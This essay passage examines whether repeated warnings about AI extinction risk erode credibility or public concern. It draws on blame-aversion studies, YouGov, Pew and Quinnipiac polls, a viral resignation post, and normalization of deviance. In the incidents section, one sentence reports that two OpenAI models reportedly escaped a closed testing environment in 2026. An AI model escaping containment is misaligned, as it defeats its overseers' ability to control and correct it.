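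*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) calls all these stories about motive clearly false. Many experts without a company to promote are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Others gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

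Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that the industry invented the danger to sell software. It does not rebut Serazio's view that a sincere warning can still work as advertising. Marcus takes this further in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* and blames independent activists. He argues that by insisting that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) was close, they gave the companies free publicity and helped make them rich and powerful. He fears that people will ignore the warnings when such AI really does arrive.

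One way to judge a warning is to ask whether the person would have given it even if there were no danger. If a company would gain from sounding the alarm either way, the alarm is weak evidence, even if it is sincere. Resigning and losing a fortune in shares is stronger evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can be mistaken. By this standard, companies can earn some trust by making sacrifices. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. But Legum called the remedies that Amodei proposed "relatively toothless".

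People who question the motives behind warnings about AI may have motives of their own. After Coxon's resignation, a wave of posts on Twitter accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found that industry insiders and political groups were doing much to spread that story, but conceded that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI too. Even Marcus, who considers Coxon's five-year warning absurd, complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) of lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The philosopher Huw Price points out in *Big bang, low bar* that people have a reason to attack whoever gives a warning that threatens their interests. Both sides have money at stake, so examining their motives won't settle whether the danger is real.

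### Why people keep quiet

If audiences punish false alarms, people who see a danger may decide to say nothing. Grace thinks this is already happening in AI, where people assume they have only one chance to raise an alarm and must save it for an undeniable danger. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested this fear in ten studies with 5,342 participants. It came out as a Global Priorities Institute working paper, and no journal seems to have published it since.

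In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never came. On a seven-point scale, their average willingness to warn was 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Their average concern about blame was 4.12 if named and 2.90 if anonymous. Being named made people more hesitant, but on average they still leaned towards warning.

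Another study varied how likely a warning was to prove wrong while keeping the expected number of deaths almost the same. Some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million. A person who warns of the first storm will probably look foolish, and participants who imagined it were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously (3.67 against 3.24). Elected local officials in the United States also preferred anonymity more strongly when the risk to their town's revenue was unlikely but large.

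Caviola and colleagues presented a similar choice to 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers imagined warning about two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but smaller. They worried more about being criticized for warning about the unlikely, severe risk (3.56) than about the likely, smaller one (2.96).

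These fears have some basis. In a further study, people judged a decision to warn as less justified when the harm did not occur, and so did judges and lawyers. Other researchers have found this outcome bias with different methods. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a well-known 1988 experiment on medical decisions with 692 people instead of 20, and again found that people rated a decision more highly when it turned out well. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found that after a harmful outcome people also thought the harm had been more probable all along. A similar bias may hurt people who warn of a disaster that never arrives, because listeners may decide afterwards that there was never much risk.

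Fear of embarrassment can keep people from warning about a disaster. For ordinary disasters, the prospect of being blamed for staying silent partly offsets that fear. It offsets less of it when the danger is extinction, because nobody would be left to blame them.

Most of the ten studies, however, measured what people said they would do in an imaginary case, or how much blame they expected, rather than following real experts who had warned and been wrong. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by the economists Debrah Meloso, Salvatore Nunnari and Marco Ottaviani, used real reports and had more encouraging results. Participants reported on an uncertain event, and evaluators then compared their reports with what happened. The evaluators put too much weight on accuracy as a sign of honesty. But many participants told the truth even when it was against their interest, and the evaluators'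 mistake reduced the incentive to lie.

### Hedged or confident language

Stating a probability seems to protect a warner's reputation. Caviola and colleagues found that when a risk did not materialize, people trusted warners more and blamed them less if they had said how likely it was. People are also more willing to warn when others have already done so or when there is objective evidence, which is a reason to publish the evidence and collect signatures on open letters. The researchers also recommend anonymous warning systems that publish experts' evidence and credentials but not their names. Anonymity would remove much of the fear of blame, but it would also prevent anyone from checking an individual's record unless the system kept a score for each anonymous expert.

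The advocate who searched for failed predictions similarly advises emphasizing uncertainty, presenting strict policies as precautions against something that might happen, and making fewer forecasts about when powerful AI will arrive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends talking about concrete harms instead of catastrophe, but for a different reason. Most people favor strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low among their concerns, and its authors doubt that governments will act without much more public pressure.

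Some activists think hedging is a mistake. One replied to the advocate that governments rarely act urgently on a carefully qualified warning, and that overconfidence damages credibility mainly among technical people, whose opinions now matter less than those of voters and ministers. This activist puts the chance of disaster at about 90% if anyone builds AI more capable than humans, and has noticed that people dismiss a chance of "only" 10%. The road-salting experiments offer some support for that worry. Seeing an accurate low probability made students less likely to take a precaution that was only just worthwhile.

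Nobody appears to have tested whether confident warnings about AI influence governments more than hedged ones do. If they do, the benefit comes early and the loss of credibility comes later, since years without a disaster count most against whoever gave the highest probability. A person who really believes the risk is 90% has to say so and accept that loss. Someone who believes it is 10% but talks as if it were certain is misleading people, which is closer to what the boy who cried wolf did.

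## Has the public grown used to AI warnings and AI incidents?

Even if people who warn about AI have lost credibility, the public hasn't necessarily stopped listening, because people can distrust whoever is warning them and still worry. They can also get bored with a danger without distrusting anyone. Several pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about AI for years. If people were growing used to the warnings, these polls should show concern falling.

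### Concern since 2023

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has since repeated the question with smaller samples.

| Date of poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | not given | not given | 36% |
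| March 2025 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

When Kevin Roose said in December 2024 that the public was starting to discount AI warnings, the polls supported him. Concern had already slipped a little in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Nanji reports in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* that it stood at 36% in a survey that ended on December 3, 2024, ten points below the first poll. It then rose to 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45% the following spring (YouGov, 2026), almost the same as in the first poll.

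The surveys from 2025 and 2026 each have a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin for a difference between two of them is √2 times as large, or nearly 6 points. So the recovery from 37% to 45% is probably real, but the latest rise, from 43% to 45%, may be due to chance.

Weariness doesn't explain why concern recovered, because the warnings continued in the meantime. Perhaps concern follows the news. The first poll came soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and YouGov quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks" before asking about extinction. A second YouGov poll that month left out the quotation and first let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again 46% were concerned, so the quotation wasn't responsible, but the letter was still in the news. If news coverage was why concern was high, concern faded as coverage declined and could return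 when coverage increased.

Answers to a broader question have changed less. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in each survey since. That share ought to have fallen somewhat by now if the public were getting used to AI, and to have risen if people took every new warning to heart.

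Using AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about human extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may account for part of this gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 64. Frequent users are more optimistic about AI in other ways. In June 2025, 51% of people who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society.

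The national figures also combine political groups whose views have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through three more years of warnings, so repetition alone can't explain why only liberals became much more worried. In the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If worry about AI becomes partisan, many people may dismiss warnings for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

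*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is 28 points higher than YouGov's spring figure, but the gap doesn't measure a rise in concern, because the polls differed. Threatening human survival is a lower bar than ending the human race, and 18% of YouGov's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly all of Quinnipiac's gave an answer. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which had hardly changed since it asked the same question in March.

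Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most people distrust these executives, some of whom are giving the warnings, but worry about AI anyway, unlike the farmers in the fable, who stop believing the boy and stop worrying about the wolf. Distrust may add to the worry, since 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. These results don't show that false alarms caused the distrust, which may have other causes.

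### Worried, but not very interested

It is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each worried 66% of people. In the same poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, only 43% had been concerned about extinction at all. Extinction from nuclear weapons can't be more likely than extinction from all causes combined, so some people evidently start worrying about a danger when a pollster names it.

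Asking people how concerned they are is also a poor way to learn how likely they think the danger is, and a worse way to learn what they would do about it. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not end humanity can honestly say they are very concerned about the possibility, because it would be appalling if it happened.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll that comes closer to separating these things. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

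That leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of voters who thought AI likely to wipe out humanity (2 in 27) put it in their top two issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes these figures uncertain, but holding this belief seems to make almost no difference to whether people treat AI as a political priority.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* noted that AI already ranked low among people's concerns in 2025, so it is hard to call this desensitization, which would require people to have cared more at some earlier time. It is also too strong to say that people don't care, because someone who can name only two issues may care a good deal about a third.

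Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The Argument's own poll slightly supports this view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority.

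People still favor precautions when pollsters ask. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for how fast companies should go, 47% wanted them to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that the public would rather slow AI development than stop it. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI should be "much more regulated" rose from 41% in March 2025 to 48% a year later. The public would not give these answers if it had stopped responding to warnings, though approving of a precaution is much easier than voting or campaigning for it.

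Polls can't isolate the effect of repetition, because so much else changes from one year to the next. Experiments can, but those by Hoes and Gilardi on stories about extinction measured people's reactions within a survey, not the effect of years of such stories.

### Why one resignation spread so far

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post passed 100 million views within days, which suggests that the public was not tired of hearing that AI might kill everyone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had been saying much the same thing since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached about 1 million views in 48 hours.

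A few posts by different people are a poor basis for inferring a trend in public interest, whether up or down. Someone who compared Leike's figure with Sharma's in February could have concluded that people were losing interest, but seven months later that conclusion would have looked wrong.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had meanwhile turned against data centers. Data centers were not yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Several trackers found that opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. People who resented AI companies for their power bills now had another reason to listen to someone accusing those companies of "gambling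 with our lives".

Coxon also had support that didn't depend on how he worded his post. Evan Hubinger, Joe Benton and a third safety researcher at Anthropic publicly backed him, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Earlier warnings had not drawn such a response from both sides of American politics.

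Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. This is almost the reverse of message fatigue. A cascade can start for reasons as trivial as which accounts first shared a post, and it can spread true and false claims equally well. So, as Lichtenberg says, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

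The view count also doesn't show that people believed Coxon. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen and can count the same person more than once, so Lichtenberg is wrong to turn the views into "over 100 million accounts". Many people who saw the post may have scrolled past it, and others shared it to attack him. About three weeks after the resignation, Quinnipiac found that expectations of harm from AI in daily life had barely changed since March. That question wasn't about extinction, which was Coxon's subject, so he may have changed some minds there, but the view count doesn't show how many.

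### Getting used to incidents

An AI incident is an event in which a system has caused harm or nearly done so, whereas a warning is about what might happen. The fear about incidents is that people will hear about so many small ones that they won't notice when they become serious.

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that went online in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news story. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database, so an event that fifty newspapers covered counts once. A death and an embarrassing chatbot error also count once each, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how much harm AI does.

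The count also depends heavily on what journalists find interesting. Suppose AI causes 200 harmful events one year and the press covers half of them. The next year it causes 400, but reporters have lost interest and cover a quarter. A database built from their stories would show 100 incidents in both years, though the number of harmful events had doubled. Reporters are less likely to cover the thousandth fraud using a faked video of someone's boss than the first. So if everyone did grow used to a kind of harm, the count might level off and the problem could seem to have stopped growing. A fashion for stories about AI can also raise the count without any increase in harm.

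The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related danger, which she called normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from safe practice because earlier ones did no great harm. She was studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, which was not supposed to happen. Because the shuttle kept coming home safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, the same mistake the patient makes in Scott Alexander's drug example.

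The same could happen with AI. A company might let an agent work with less supervision than its own rules require, see nothing bad happen, and make the exception a habit. But the people who got used to damaged seals worked on the shuttle, and most of the public had never heard of the problem. Vaughan's idea is therefore a better guide to what may go wrong inside AI companies and among their customers than to how the public will react. In at least one recent case, insiders did respond with concern. After two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment in 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. However, normalization begins with minor events, so the response to such a dramatic one may not show how insiders react to small lapses.

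There is a good argument that keeping records prevents people from growing used to incidents. Aviation investigators study near misses as well as crashes, because a failure that looks like bad luck on one flight may turn out to be a pattern across twenty. A public database could reveal similar patterns in AI incidents and remind people of harms that the press no longer covers. But a record helps only if someone acts on it. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had documented damage to the shuttle's seals, and its engineers reviewed it repeatedly but still found reasons to fly.

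Polls about particular harms give an indirect way to check whether the public is getting used to them. YouGov (2025) asked in March 2025 about fifteen possible results of AI, and YouGov asked about the same fifteen a year later. The share of people who were "very concerned" rose for thirteen of them. These are some of the largest and smallest changes:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, March 2025 | Very concerned, spring 2026 |
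|---|---|---|
| Less human oversight of decisions | 47% | 57% |
| Worse mental health problems | 33% | 43% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 53% | 54% |
| Help for criminals | 40% | 39% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | 45% |

Deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio) are a useful test because they are no longer new, and more people are still strongly worried about them than about anything else on YouGov's list. But the share who were at least "somewhat concerned" about them fell from 85% to 81%. In 2026 each person saw only ten of the fifteen items, so most of the changes are small enough to be chance. The rises of ten points are too large for that, and there is no sign of a general decline in concern.

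Opinion about jobs comes closest to the pattern that desensitization would produce. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Yet in YouGov's surveys, the share of workers concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI barely moved, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in spring 2026. Workers may have heard the warning so often that it no longer frightens them. Many may instead expect the losses to happen to somebody else, since 74% of Americans told YouGov that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI.
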